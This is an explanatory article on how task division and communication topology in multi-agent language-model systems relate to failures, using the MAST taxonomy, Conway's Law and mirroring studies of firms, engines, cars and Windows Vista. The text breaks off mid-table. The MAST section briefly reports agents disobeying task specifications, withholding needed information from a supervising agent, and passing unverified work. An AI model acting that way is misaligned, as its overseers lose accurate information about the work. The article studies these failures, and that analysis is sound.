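# How orchestration architecture shapes failure modes in multi-agent AI systems

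## Agent teams, their task dependencies and their communication links

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that work together on one job. A language model produces text in response to text, and an agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching the web, editing a file or running a command. People use these systems to write software, control groups of robots and plan laboratory experiments. A person or program has to divide the job among the agents and decide which of them can exchange information. These two choices make up the system's orchestration architecture.

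In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran seven open-source multi-agent systems and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system and the benchmark. The models they used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a team built today would fail. But when the researchers changed the design of one system and kept its model, its success rate rose, so it is reasonable to look for some causes of failure in the architecture.

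### The parts of an agent team

Cemri and colleagues define an agent by its instructions (its initial state), its conversation so far (its current state), and its ability to act on its surroundings through tools. An agent's information about a particular job comes from the instructions and the conversation, so two agents that run on the same underlying model share no information about the job unless text passes from one to the other.

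The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. According to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, a central orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. A worker agent carries out one assigned part. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic to its coding tool, calls workers "subagents". Each subagent starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), does its task and returns only the result.

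A handoff happens when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Anthropic gives the example of a pipeline in which one worker designs an interface and writes the design to a file, a second builds the software from that file, and a third writes tests for that software. Anything the first worker considered but left out of the file never reaches the second.

After a run, investigators work from the execution trace. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tuple T = (A, M, R, S). A is the set of agents with their declared roles, and M is the stream of messages, each with a time, a sender, a receiver and its content. R holds the tool outputs, and S holds the state outside the conversation. The traces that Cemri and colleagues first studied averaged more than 15,000 lines.

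### Why builders split jobs

The most obvious reason to divide work among agents is speed, since workers can run in parallel. Cemri and colleagues also list combining specialised models, letting agents with different lines of reasoning argue, and isolating context. Isolation gets the most attention from practitioners. A worker can read dozens of files and return a one-page summary, which leaves the orchestrator's context free for the main task. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that protecting the orchestrator's working memory in this way matters more than saving time, though Garg calls the argument exploratory and bases it on a single incident. Isolation also helps with review, because a fresh worker does not inherit the assumptions of the agent whose work it checks.

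The drawback of this isolation is that a summary keeps the orchestrator's context short by leaving things out, and nobody can be sure in advance which omissions will matter. Anthropic advises against using subagents when each step needs the full output of the previous one, when two workers would edit the same file, or when workers need to coordinate with each other. In October 2026, it also told developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. Cemri and colleagues note that the gains of agent teams over single agents are often minimal.

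### Four communication topologies

A communication topology is the pattern of who can send information to whom. Most work on agent teams follows the four-topology scheme in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, a survey by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024).

In a layered topology, agents are arranged in levels with distinct roles and exchange messages mainly within their own level or with adjacent levels. The systems that the survey classes as layered include ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The work passes through design, coding and testing, and two agents converse at each step.

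In a centralized topology, agents communicate through one central agent or a small central group, forming a star when drawn as a diagram. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for tasks that involve web pages and files, has this topology.

Agents in a decentralized topology talk directly to each other as peers. Guo and colleagues classify a 2023 debate method by Du and colleagues as decentralized. In this method, several agents each answer a question and then argue over several rounds until they converge. The "agent teams" feature of Claude Code is a more recent example. According to Anthropic's documentation, teammates message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list.

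With a shared message pool, agents publish messages to a common store, and each subscribes to the kinds of message relevant to its role. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, introduced this arrangement.

Real systems do not always fit one label. Guo and colleagues list MetaGPT as both layered and a shared message pool, while Cemri and colleagues describe it as an assembly line. The use of "hierarchical" varies even more. Guo and colleagues use it to explain "layered", and *InconLens* uses it in place of "layered". Another survey, *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), treats hierarchical systems as a separate class from centralized and decentralized ones. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses hierarchy to define the pattern of one lead agent with subagents, which is a centralized system in Guo and colleagues' scheme.

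Much of the confusion between centralized and layered systems comes from mixing authority with communication. One agent can be in charge of four others in either a star or a chain of levels, so it makes more sense to classify a system by who messages whom than by rank. A hierarchy is centralized if it has a single orchestrator and the workers report only to it. It is layered if it has several levels and messages pass from each level to the next. The two can still be hard to distinguish in practice. When Liu and colleagues used a program to infer topologies from execution traces, it mislabelled 44 of 256 ChatDev traces. In some of these, it classified the layered chain as centralized because the first agent did more coordinating than ChatDev's design suggests.

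### A billing system as an example

A hypothetical company has a billing system that handles only US dollars. An orchestrator must add support for other currencies and divides the job among four workers. The schema worker changes the database schema, which defines how the system stores invoices. The API worker changes the API, the interface through which other programs create and read invoices. The tests worker writes automated tests, and the documentation worker writes the guide for developers who use the API.

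The four parts have technical dependencies, which means that a change in one part may require a change in another. For example, if the schema worker decides to store a three-letter currency code beside every amount, the API has to accept and return that code, the tests have to check both the stored records and the API's replies, and the documentation has to explain the API's new field. Each row of the table below shows what one part depends on.

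| Part | Schema | API | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schema** | – | no | no | no |
| **API** | yes | – | no | no |
| **Tests** | yes | yes | – | no |
| **Documentation** | no | yes | no | – |

Now suppose the company uses a centralized topology in which workers report only to the orchestrator. The second table shows who can send information to whom, with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns.

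| Sender | Orchestrator | Schema worker | API worker | Tests worker | Documentation worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator** | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Schema worker** | yes | – | no | no | no |
| **API worker** | yes | no | – | no | no |
| **Tests worker** | yes | no | no | – | no |
| **Documentation worker** | yes | no | no | no | – |

The workers have four dependencies among them but no direct links, so every dependency has to run through the orchestrator. The tests worker learns about the currency code only if the schema worker reports it and the orchestrator sees that it matters for the tests and passes it on. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in a code-review team, where a security worker finds a flaw that affects an architecture worker's task. It warns that after several handoffs critical details are often "lost or summarized away". The warning comes from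 engineering experience, and the article gives no measurements.

A different topology would change the second table but not the dependency table, which describes the job rather than the team. In a chain from schema to API to tests to documentation, direct links cover two of the four dependencies, API on schema and tests on API. The tests worker learns about the schema only through the API worker, and the documentation worker learns about the API only through the tests worker. The chain also links tests to documentation, which no dependency requires. If all four workers could message each other, their six pairwise links would cover all four dependencies and leave two links unneeded. With a shared message pool, the links depend on which messages each worker subscribes to.

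The communication table lists the messages agents can send, so finding out which ones they sent requires the execution trace. The table can also miss links that do not look like messages. For example, if all four workers share a folder of code, the tests worker can read the schema file once the schema worker has finished. The table should therefore count shared files as links.

Builders do split jobs like this one. The pipeline in Anthropic's guide to subagents, which covers interface design, software and tests, is nearly the same job. A cautious builder might still choose not to split it, because Anthropic recommends an orchestrator with subagents where the parts have "minimal interdependence", and here four of the six pairs of workers depend on each other.

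### A taxonomy of failures

Testing whether either table predicts failure requires a way to describe failures. The most widely used is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, developed by Cemri and colleagues. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks without a prior list of errors, and each spent more than 20 hours on the work. They recorded every kind of failure they saw and stopped when new traces revealed no further kinds. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds their agreement, measured on only 15 traces, had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

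The team then used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to apply the taxonomy more widely, producing a dataset of 1,642 annotated traces from seven frameworks. On traces that the experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with them was lower, at 0.77. Most labels in the dataset come from the model, so they are good but less consistent than a score of 0.88 would mean.

MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. *System design issues* come from the architecture, the instructions or the handling of the conversation. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns in information flow and coordination during the run. *Task verification* covers stopping too early and checking results badly. Some later work uses other names for the categories; Liu and colleagues, for instance, call the first "Agent-Level Specification".

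The failure mode "disobey task specification", one of the system design issues, accounts for 11.8% of the recorded failures. In one example, ChatDev was asked for a word game that did not rely on a fixed word list, but it wrote a program with a fixed list. "No or incomplete verification", which falls under task verification, accounts for 8.2%. In one case, ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess.

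"Information withholding", under inter-agent misalignment, is the failure mode most closely related to the two tables. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. The two agents were already in conversation, so a communication table would have shown a link between them even though the agent did not pass on the format.

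Withholding information makes up only 0.85% of recorded failures, and ignoring another agent's input another 1.9%, but these low figures are not good evidence that communication hardly matters. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information looks much the same in a trace whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context, so these modes are hard to tell apart. The name "inter-agent misalignment" can also make communication failures seem more common than they are, because the largest mode in that category, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which needs no second agent. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the taxonomy to 310 runs of an agent that investigates computer outages, and found this mismatch in 94% of the traces from GPT-OSS-120B and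 31% of those from Gemini-3-Flash.

MAST also reflects the systems its makers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in those systems share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some of MAST's failure modes, such as the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Decentralized teams are also scarce in the data. None of the 851 MAST traces that Liu and colleagues selected for their reliable topology labels came from a decentralized team.

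Even so, the taxonomy supplies a common vocabulary for what went wrong in a run, while the two tables describe the job and the team before the run begins. Researchers have long compared tables like these for human organisations. Their mirroring hypothesis holds that communication within an organisation corresponds to the dependencies in its work. The billing team's communication links clearly do not match its task dependencies. Can we predict where the run will go wrong from either table, or from the difference between them?

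## The mirroring hypothesis and the evidence for it in human organisations

Two writers arrived at the mirroring hypothesis separately in the late 1960s and gave opposite accounts of its cause. The organisation theorist James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that the work should determine who is grouped with whom. Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that the way an organisation communicates determines what it can design.

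### Conway's argument

Conway concludes that organising a design team at all biases what it will design. Managers can't assign people to the parts of a system without some idea of what the parts are, so they have to divide the system provisionally before anyone has designed it. They then form a group for each part and delegate the work. Each delegation narrows what a group looks into, and some designs become impossible because the groups that would have to develop them together can't communicate.

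The main step of the argument is about any two parts of a system, x and y, designed by groups X and Y. If the parts connect, the groups must have negotiated the interface between them; if not, they had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the system's connections therefore matches a diagram of the groups' communication, except that parts designed by the same group become a single point in the second. Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving match a homomorphism.

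Conway supports the argument with anecdotes. In one, a research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for the language COBOL, and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because it had not proved its thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it instead, and the software engineer Fred Brooks gave the idea its usual name, Conway's Law.

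The rejection was reasonable. Conway puts "proof" in quotation marks and concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. His argument also covers only connections that work. If two parts depend on each other and neither group notices, nobody negotiates and the system may break. People who study failures are therefore most interested in cases where Conway's two diagrams do not match.

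### Thompson's version

Thompson reasoned from the limits on how much information people can handle. People whose tasks depend on each other have to communicate and settle disagreements, and both are easier within one group. He recommended ranking tasks by interdependence, putting the most interdependent ones in the same group, and then combining those groups into larger ones. The resulting hierarchy also gives people somewhere to take disputes between groups.

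*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) points out that the two accounts make different predictions when two very different organisations build the same product. If the work determines the organisation, people in both should communicate in similar ways, whereas if the organisation determines the design, the two products should have different designs.

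Neither account has to be right in every case. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, observe that management scholars tend to treat technical dependencies as facts of nature, while engineers tend to treat the organisation as fixed. People can change either with some effort, and the general form of the hypothesis predicts only that the two will correspond.

### A definition with two matrices

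Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring by comparing two matrices, one of technical dependencies between tasks and one of ties between people. In their example, Alice has Task 1, Bob has Task 2 and Carol has Task 3, and the only dependency is that Task 2 depends on Task 1. The technical dependency matrix, which has the same form as the billing team's dependency table, therefore has one mark, in the row for Task 2 and the column for Task 1. If the organisation mirrors the job, the matrix of ties has its mark in the same cell, for a tie between Alice and Bob, and Carol has no tie to either. By this definition, the centralized billing team is unmirrored because its workers have no direct links.

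A tie can be a communication channel, a shared workplace or a common employer. Researchers often use the last two as stand-ins for the first because conversations are hard to observe. Colfer and Baldwin also restrict dependency to what organisation theorists call epistemic interdependence, where one person has to predict what another will do in order to choose well. If Alice's output always follows a published standard, Bob can rely on the standard and has less need to talk to Alice.

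Mirroring saves attention because people communicate where problems are likely to come up and can ignore each other elsewhere. But an arrangement can be common without being good, so Colfer and Baldwin separate two hypotheses. The descriptive hypothesis is that ties between people are more likely where there are dependencies between their tasks. The normative hypothesis, the only one of the two about failure, is that mirrored organisations perform well and unmirrored ones perform poorly.

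### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals in 2009, followed references, and updated their sample in 2015. They kept 142 studies that examined both technical dependencies and organisational ties, of which 68 were descriptive and 74 normative. The descriptive results differ sharply between firms and open collaborative projects, which are mostly open-source software projects where volunteers choose their own tasks and share the results.

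| Descriptive studies | Mirrored | Partially mirrored | Unmirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms (50 studies)** | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| **Open collaborative projects (18 studies)** | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Only part of the 70% figure for firms is direct evidence about communication. Of the 35 studies that found mirroring, 12 found that communication followed technical dependencies. Another 13 found that firms tended to outsource the more modular components, and 7 described whole industries reorganising after a change in technology. The 16 studies conducted within single firms are closest to the situation of an agent team. Of these, 12 found mirroring, 3 found partial mirroring and 1 found none.

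The normative studies of firms compare how an organisation was set up with how well it did.

| Normative studies of firms | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirrored** | 21 | 6 |
| **Partially mirrored** | 20 | 0 |
| **Unmirrored** | 13 | 10 |

Colfer and Baldwin give the total as 64, but the counts add up to 70, so their total seems to leave out the six mirrored organisations that performed poorly. On these counts, 78% of the mirrored cases and 57% of the unmirrored ones performed well. The difference favours the normative hypothesis, but mirroring is not a requirement, since 13 cases performed well without it.

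These success rates don't show how often each arrangement works. Colfer and Baldwin warn that management researchers like to study best practice and therefore choose successful firms, and they suspect this is why no partially mirrored organisation in the sample performed poorly. Other firms may have tried partial mirroring and failed without anyone writing about them. The ten unmirrored failures are more informative because Colfer and Baldwin traced all of them to premature modularization.

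### Dividing the work too early

Premature modularization means dividing work into separate parts before anyone understands the dependencies among them. Each firm in these ten studies believed that its product was modular, meaning that the parts had few dependencies on each other, and organised its people or suppliers to match. But the product had latent dependencies, which nobody had recognised when the firm divided the work. When those dependencies surfaced, the people affected had no established way to coordinate, and the firm dealt with each problem ad hoc.

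In one of the cases, Ford and several other carmakers tried in the 1990s and early 2000s to hand the design and testing of whole modules to their suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly, working out along the way how the parts of a car affect each other, and appeared to be succeeding by the time of the review.

Companies can misunderstand each other even when the interface between them is written down. Chrysler outsourced the windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee with explicit specifications, but the supplier misunderstood some of them. The design failed and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt, engineers from both sides met in person and spoke by phone every day, and the design worked.

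Conway had already described the pressure that leads to this mistake. Designers are most tempted to delegate when a system is becoming too complicated for them to understand, which is also when they are least able to divide it well. A deadline and available staff add to the temptation, since missing the deadline while people sit idle looks like mismanagement.

Before the trouble started, comparing the two matrices would have shown no mismatch at these firms, because a dependency matrix includes only the dependencies known to the person who fills it in, and the firms' organisation matched the ones they knew about. Investigators often find a latent dependency only after it has caused a failure, so "premature modularization" is easier to diagnose afterwards than to predict.

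### Five pairs of software products

MacCormack and colleagues tested Conway's claim that an organisation's structure shapes the design of its products. They paired five large open-source products with products of the same type that small, close-knit teams had developed, mostly inside companies. The open-source projects were loosely coupled organisations. GnuCash, a personal finance program, had 138 contributors from 76 organisations and 27 countries, while its counterpart, MyBooks, came from a handful of programmers at a single site.

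The researchers measured how tightly each product's source files depended on each other. One file depends on another if its code calls a function in that file. They recorded these calls in a matrix M, with a 1 wherever the row's file calls the column's file. Powers of M show indirect dependencies, with M² showing chains of two calls, M³ showing chains of three, and so on. Adding M and its powers to a matrix that counts each file as depending on itself shows every file that a change could reach. The propagation cost is the share of cells in the combined matrix that are not zero, which equals the average percentage of the system that a change to one file could affect.

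In the billing job, a change to the schema can reach all four parts, counting the schema itself. Such a change reaches the documentation through the API. A change to the API can reach three parts, and a change to the tests or the documentation reaches only that part. Together, these dependencies fill nine of the sixteen cells, so the propagation cost is 56%.

| Product type | Loosely coupled organisation | Tightly coupled organisation | Ratio |
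|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal finance** | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| **Word processor** | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| **Spreadsheet** | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| **Operating system** | Linux (larger version), 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| **Operating system** | Linux (smaller version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| **Database** | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

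In all five pairs, the product from the looser organisation was more modular. The probability of this happening by chance is about 3%. MacCormack and colleagues describe differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest gap within a pair is about sixfold. A ratio close to eight appears only between StarCalc and Linux, which do different jobs.

Counting direct dependencies would have missed much of this. StarCalc had slightly fewer direct dependencies for its size than Gnumeric, but its propagation cost was more than twice as high because its dependencies formed longer chains. MacCormack and colleagues add that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular, but that the source code rarely is.

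Gnumeric is the outlier among the open-source products. The researchers looked into its history and found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, so the project was less loosely coupled than its open-source licence suggested. They count this as further support for mirroring, but it is weaker than the main comparison because they looked for the explanation after seeing the result. They also acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with Gnumeric's tangled design discouraging new contributors.

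The same uncertainty affects the whole study, since any of three causes would produce the pattern in the table. Developers who rarely meet may create fewer connections between their files, as Conway would predict. But the founders of an open-source project may choose a modular design to attract volunteers, or volunteers may join only projects that are already modular. The two kinds of organisation also differ in goals, location and authority as well as communication, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. It also didn't measure whether the more modular products worked better, so it supports only the descriptive hypothesis.

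### Why open-source projects seem to give conflicting results

The five pairs seem to show mirroring in open-source software, while most of the open-source studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review found none. The results are compatible because they come from different tests. MacCormack and colleagues compared whole organisations with whole products and did not check whether two developers whose files depended on each other were in contact. Colfer and Baldwin's descriptive hypothesis concerns this finer level, where ties between people should match dependencies between the parts they work on.

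A project can pass one test and fail the other. In a large volunteer project, few files may depend on each other and few contributors may communicate. Both the code and the organisation are then looser than a company's, as Conway would expect. Yet the contributors who do communicate may be working on unrelated files, while those whose files are connected never exchange a message. Of the five open-project studies that the review counts as mirrored, four found that the code was modular and easy to understand, and only one found that communication followed technical dependencies.

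Some of the ten studies without mirroring are also weaker counterexamples than they seem. Five describe groups that work together intensely for a short time and then break up. In the FreeBSD operating system project, for instance, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. Colfer and Baldwin say that such groups hardly contradict the hypothesis, because their members are in close contact while the work lasts. A record of long-term ties would miss that contact. Four other studies found core developers who contribute to many modules, and Colfer and Baldwin consider the tenth study flawed.

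### When a good match becomes a trap

An organisation that has divided its work correctly can still perform poorly if the technology changes. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap, and five of the six mirrored organisations that performed poorly fell into it.

The best-known example comes from *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), a study of companies that made photolithographic alignment equipment, which chipmakers use to position circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Each new generation of this equipment was an architectural innovation, meaning that it changed how the components fit together, and each time a different company took the lead. The established companies had built their knowledge of how the components interact into their communication channels and problem-solving routines. When the interactions changed, that knowledge lost its value, and the companies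 found this hard to notice. Another study in the review found that relying on ties developed for an older design led to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

Partial mirroring is the usual protection against both the trap and premature modularization. In a partially mirrored organisation, someone knows more about the whole system than their own task requires. The typical case is a systems integrator, which assembles a complex product from parts that other companies make. It may leave most of the detailed work to its suppliers but keep engineers who understand the suppliers' technology, so that it can recognise when a change in one part will cause problems in another. Maintaining this extra knowledge costs money, so strict mirroring is cheaper while a technology is stable and well understood.

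More recent evidence suggests that firms accept the drawbacks of closer integration when failure would be expensive. *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo, 2022) surveyed 173 firms that assemble computer systems. Among firms that had adopted an industry-standard modular design, those whose customers demanded high performance or reliability kept their organisations more integrated than the design alone would suggest. The data come from a single point in time and don't show whether the more integrated firms delivered more reliable systems.

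In 13 cases in Colfer and Baldwin's review, organisations did well without even partial mirroring. In nine of them, separate companies managed close technical dependencies through long-term relationships based on trust and repeated dealings. Most of these nine are poor evidence that people can do without communication, because although the partners had no common employer, many of them shared technical information constantly. The other four cases challenge Conway more strongly, since close-knit teams inside companies deliberately built modular products that did not resemble their own organisation. For example, Netscape released the code of its Mozilla web browser to open-source developers, who rejected it as too complex. A team at the company then redesigned it to be more modular while keeping the same functions.

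### Coordination through a shared artefact

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating directly. In stigmergy, each person looks at the current state of a shared piece of work, changes it, and leaves the result for others to find. Biologists use the term for how social insects coordinate. Colfer and Baldwin apply it to open-source projects, where a contributor can read the code, submit a small change and see what happens. If the change causes damage, someone can undo it with version-control tools.

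Stigmergy depends on the work being visible and easy to change, so it suits software better than aircraft engines. It also fits the finding that open projects often show little mirroring. If contributors can learn what they need to know from the code, a researcher who looks for messages between them will find few, even where coordination is good.

Colfer and Baldwin say stigmergy works only if each task is epistemically independent of the others, so that each person can choose the best action without exchanging information with anyone else. They find the best evidence for stigmergy in small contributions. The more complex and interdependent parts of open-source projects tend to fall to a small group of core contributors who communicate with each other often.

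The billing team's shared folder is enough for the tests worker, who can wait for the finished schema file and read it. But if the schema and API workers start at the same time, each has to decide whether to represent an amount as 12.50 dollars or 1,250 cents. Each choice depends on the other, and the folder doesn't contain either one yet.

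## Whether mismatched communication predicts defects

Communication usually follows technical dependencies inside firms, but this doesn't show that products fail where the two don't match. The normative studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review compare whole organisations, so they can't settle this either. A more direct test is to find the dependencies within a single project that nobody talked about and check whether the defects are there.

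### How to calculate congruence

The usual measure of how well communication matches dependencies is congruence, the share of needed communication links that exist. The software researcher Marcelo Cataldo and his colleagues introduced it in the 2000s. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), by Cataldo and Herbsleb, used it to study defects.

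The calculation starts with two matrices. The task assignment matrix, TA, has a row for each developer and a column for each file, and records who changed which files. The task dependency matrix, TD, has files in both its rows and its columns, and counts how often each pair of files changed together in earlier work. Together they give the coordination requirements, CR:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TAᵀ is the transpose of TA, with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication connects each developer to the files that tend to change with their own. The second connects those files to the people who work on them, so each cell of CR shows how closely two developers' work is connected.

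Suppose three developers maintain a payroll program. Ana works on the tax file, Ben on the salaries and pensions files, and Chloe on the reports file. The table shows how often each pair of files has changed together.

| | Tax | Salaries | Pensions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax** | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Salaries** | 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Pensions** | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **Reports** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

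Ana's file has changed together with one of Ben's files three times and with the other twice, so their cell in CR is 5. The cell for Ben and Chloe is 1 and the cell for Ana and Chloe is 0, so two pairs need to coordinate. If Ana and Ben are on the same team and Chloe is on another, one of the two needed links exists and congruence is 50%. Ana and Chloe could talk every day without changing that figure, because their work doesn't require them to coordinate.

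If Ben moved to Chloe's team, congruence would still be 50%, even though he would have swapped a link worth 5 for a link worth 1. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* criticises the original formula for treating all links as equal, however much communication they require.

The result also depends on which dependencies go into TD. MacCormack and colleagues counted function calls, but Cataldo and Herbsleb had earlier found that files changing together were a better guide to who needed to coordinate. Two files may have to change together without either calling the other, for example because both assume the same date format. However, a history of joint changes misses dependencies that have not yet forced two files to change together.

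### Defects and delays in two software projects

Cataldo and Herbsleb studied two large projects at different companies. In project A, 114 developers at three North American sites built a data storage system. In project B, 380 developers at eight sites in Europe and India built software for cars. For both projects, the researchers counted two developers as linked if they belonged to the same team (structural congruence) or worked at the same location (geographical congruence). For project A, chat logs and comments on change requests also showed who had discussed a task with whom.

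The study then identified which files developers later had to change to fix a defect. For project A, it used defects reported after release. For project B, it used defects found in integration and system testing, because defects are rare in cars already on sale. The statistical model also accounted for each file's size, the size of the changes to it, and its dependencies.

Files with higher structural congruence were less likely to have defects. From the lowest to the highest congruence observed, the estimated probability of a defect fell by 18.6% in project A and 7.6% in project B. These reductions are relative, so the project A figure would take a probability of 50% to about 41%. Geographical congruence made a significant difference only in project B. In project A, congruence in chat and in comments also went with fewer defects. This is the study's best evidence about communication itself,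 since teammates don't necessarily talk.

The pattern of dependencies had a much larger effect than congruence. Some files are clustered, meaning that the files they depend on also depend on each other, while others connect files that otherwise have little to do with each other. The estimated probability of a defect was lower for the most clustered files than for the least clustered, by 71.6% in project A and 90.4% in project B. The dependencies could have predicted fairly well where the defects would be, without any data on who talked to whom.

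Developers also worked faster when congruence was higher. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, by Betz, Moss and colleagues, reports that in the original analysis of project A, developers completed change requests in 32% less time when their coordination matched their needs. Cataldo and Herbsleb found an effect in the same direction in project B. Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect by itself, and developers' experience mattered more.

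On average, 2.9 of a developer's 27.2 coordination needs in project A were new each month, and 5.3 of 25.8 in project B. Structural congruence declined in both projects as dependencies between teams accumulated, so even a division of work that fitted at the start would have needed revising.

Betz and colleagues describe a study with mixed results for congruence. It covered 151 developers at seven sites and looked at builds, in which a system compiles the current code and may test it. Higher congruence was associated with more successful continuous builds but less successful integration builds. The integration result is hard for the theory to explain, because integration combines the work of different teams, so talking to the right people should help most there.

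### Missing conversations in a jet engine project

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines where mismatches occurred in the development of the PW4098, a Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, and each component had its own design team. The researchers asked experts which components affected each other, for instance by transferring heat or vibration, and classified each of these interfaces as strong or weak. They then asked each team whom it had gone to for technical information.

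The table covers all 2,862 ordered pairs of components. The order matters because one component can affect another without being affected in return.

| | Teams communicated | Teams did not communicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong interface** | 180 | 70 |
| **Weak interface** | 169 | 150 |
| **No interface identified** | 74 | 2,219 |

Communication matched the design in about 90% of pairs, but that figure overstates how well they matched because most pairs had neither an interface nor any communication. Of the 569 interfaces the experts identified, 220 (39%) had no matching communication. Teams missed 28% of the strong interfaces and 47% of the weak ones.

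The share of interfaces without matching communication rose to 52% when the components belonged to different systems and their teams to different groups. Teams talked much less across these boundaries in general, and once Sosa and colleagues allowed for that, teams matched their communication to cross-boundary interfaces better than expected. Even so, a larger proportion of interfaces lacked matching communication across boundaries than within them. Strong cross-boundary interfaces were no more likely than weak ones to have matching communication. In later interviews, engineers said they had mistaken many strong cross-boundary interfaces for weak ones.

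Some missing links were less serious than they appear in the table. Within a group, a team could often learn what it needed from a third team in contact with both sides. The researchers found no such general pattern across groups.

Overlooking a weak interface typically caused a very small loss of performance or durability. But two of the programme's major setbacks came from strong interfaces that teams working on different systems had overlooked. One overloaded parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other went unnoticed until the first engines entered service, and fixing it cost substantially more. These cases show how a lack of communication between teams can lead to a failure, but the researchers didn't count failures at every interface, so the study gives no failure rates for matched and unmatched ones.

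The 74 cases of communication without a known interface were also useful. Some teams discovered interfaces that the experts hadn't listed while investigating problems they remembered from earlier engines. By contrast, in two cases teams relied on a shared requirements document and saw no need to meet, so they missed loads that the document left out. The congruence formula doesn't count conversations outside the known dependencies, although they are one of the few ways to find latent dependencies before they cause trouble.

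### Warranty repairs on cars

In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) used a better measure of failure, warranty repairs at a large carmaker. They couldn't survey the engineers, many of whom had changed jobs since designing the cars, and the company considered using email and phone records too intrusive. Instead, they used engineering change orders, which record changes to parts during design, according to the trade website Reliable Plant. These orders showed how the subsystems were connected and which engineers had dealt with each other.

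Gokpinar and colleagues defined a subsystem's coordination deficit as the amount by which its connections to other subsystems exceeded the communication between the engineers responsible. They found that subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs in cars from the 2005 model year, then repeated the analysis for 2006.

In the 2006 data, the deficit ranged from 0.001 to 0.291, and its coefficient was 2.44. A subsystem with the largest deficit would therefore have about 0.7 more warranty incidents than one with the smallest, or about 16% of the average of 4.5. The control variables alone, which included the previous year's warranty incidents, explained 64.3% of the variation between subsystems, and adding the deficit raised this to 69.7%. The model with the deficit left out how central each subsystem was in the car's design. Centrality correlates with the deficit at 0.52, so it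 may account for some of the apparent effect of poor coordination.

Subsystems of medium centrality had the most warranty problems. Wallace Hopp, one of the researchers, told Reliable Plant that people tend to overlook systems in the middle because everyone expects the complex ones to be difficult and gives them attention, while simple ones need little coordination. Hopp also estimated that inadequate communication caused about 20% of design problems. Managers attributed about 40% of all quality problems to design, which would make communication responsible for roughly 8% of the total.

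### Ownership and distance in Windows Vista

The largest of these studies is also the least direct test of mirroring. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) analysed Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries (compiled program files). It used eight measures of the organisation behind each binary to try to predict which ones would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

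| Measure | What it records for each binary |
|---|---|
| **Number of engineers** | Current employees who edited it |
| **Number of ex-engineers** | People who edited it and have since left |
| **Edit frequency** | Total number of edits |
| **Depth of master ownership** | How far down the hierarchy one manager's staff still account for over 75% of edits |
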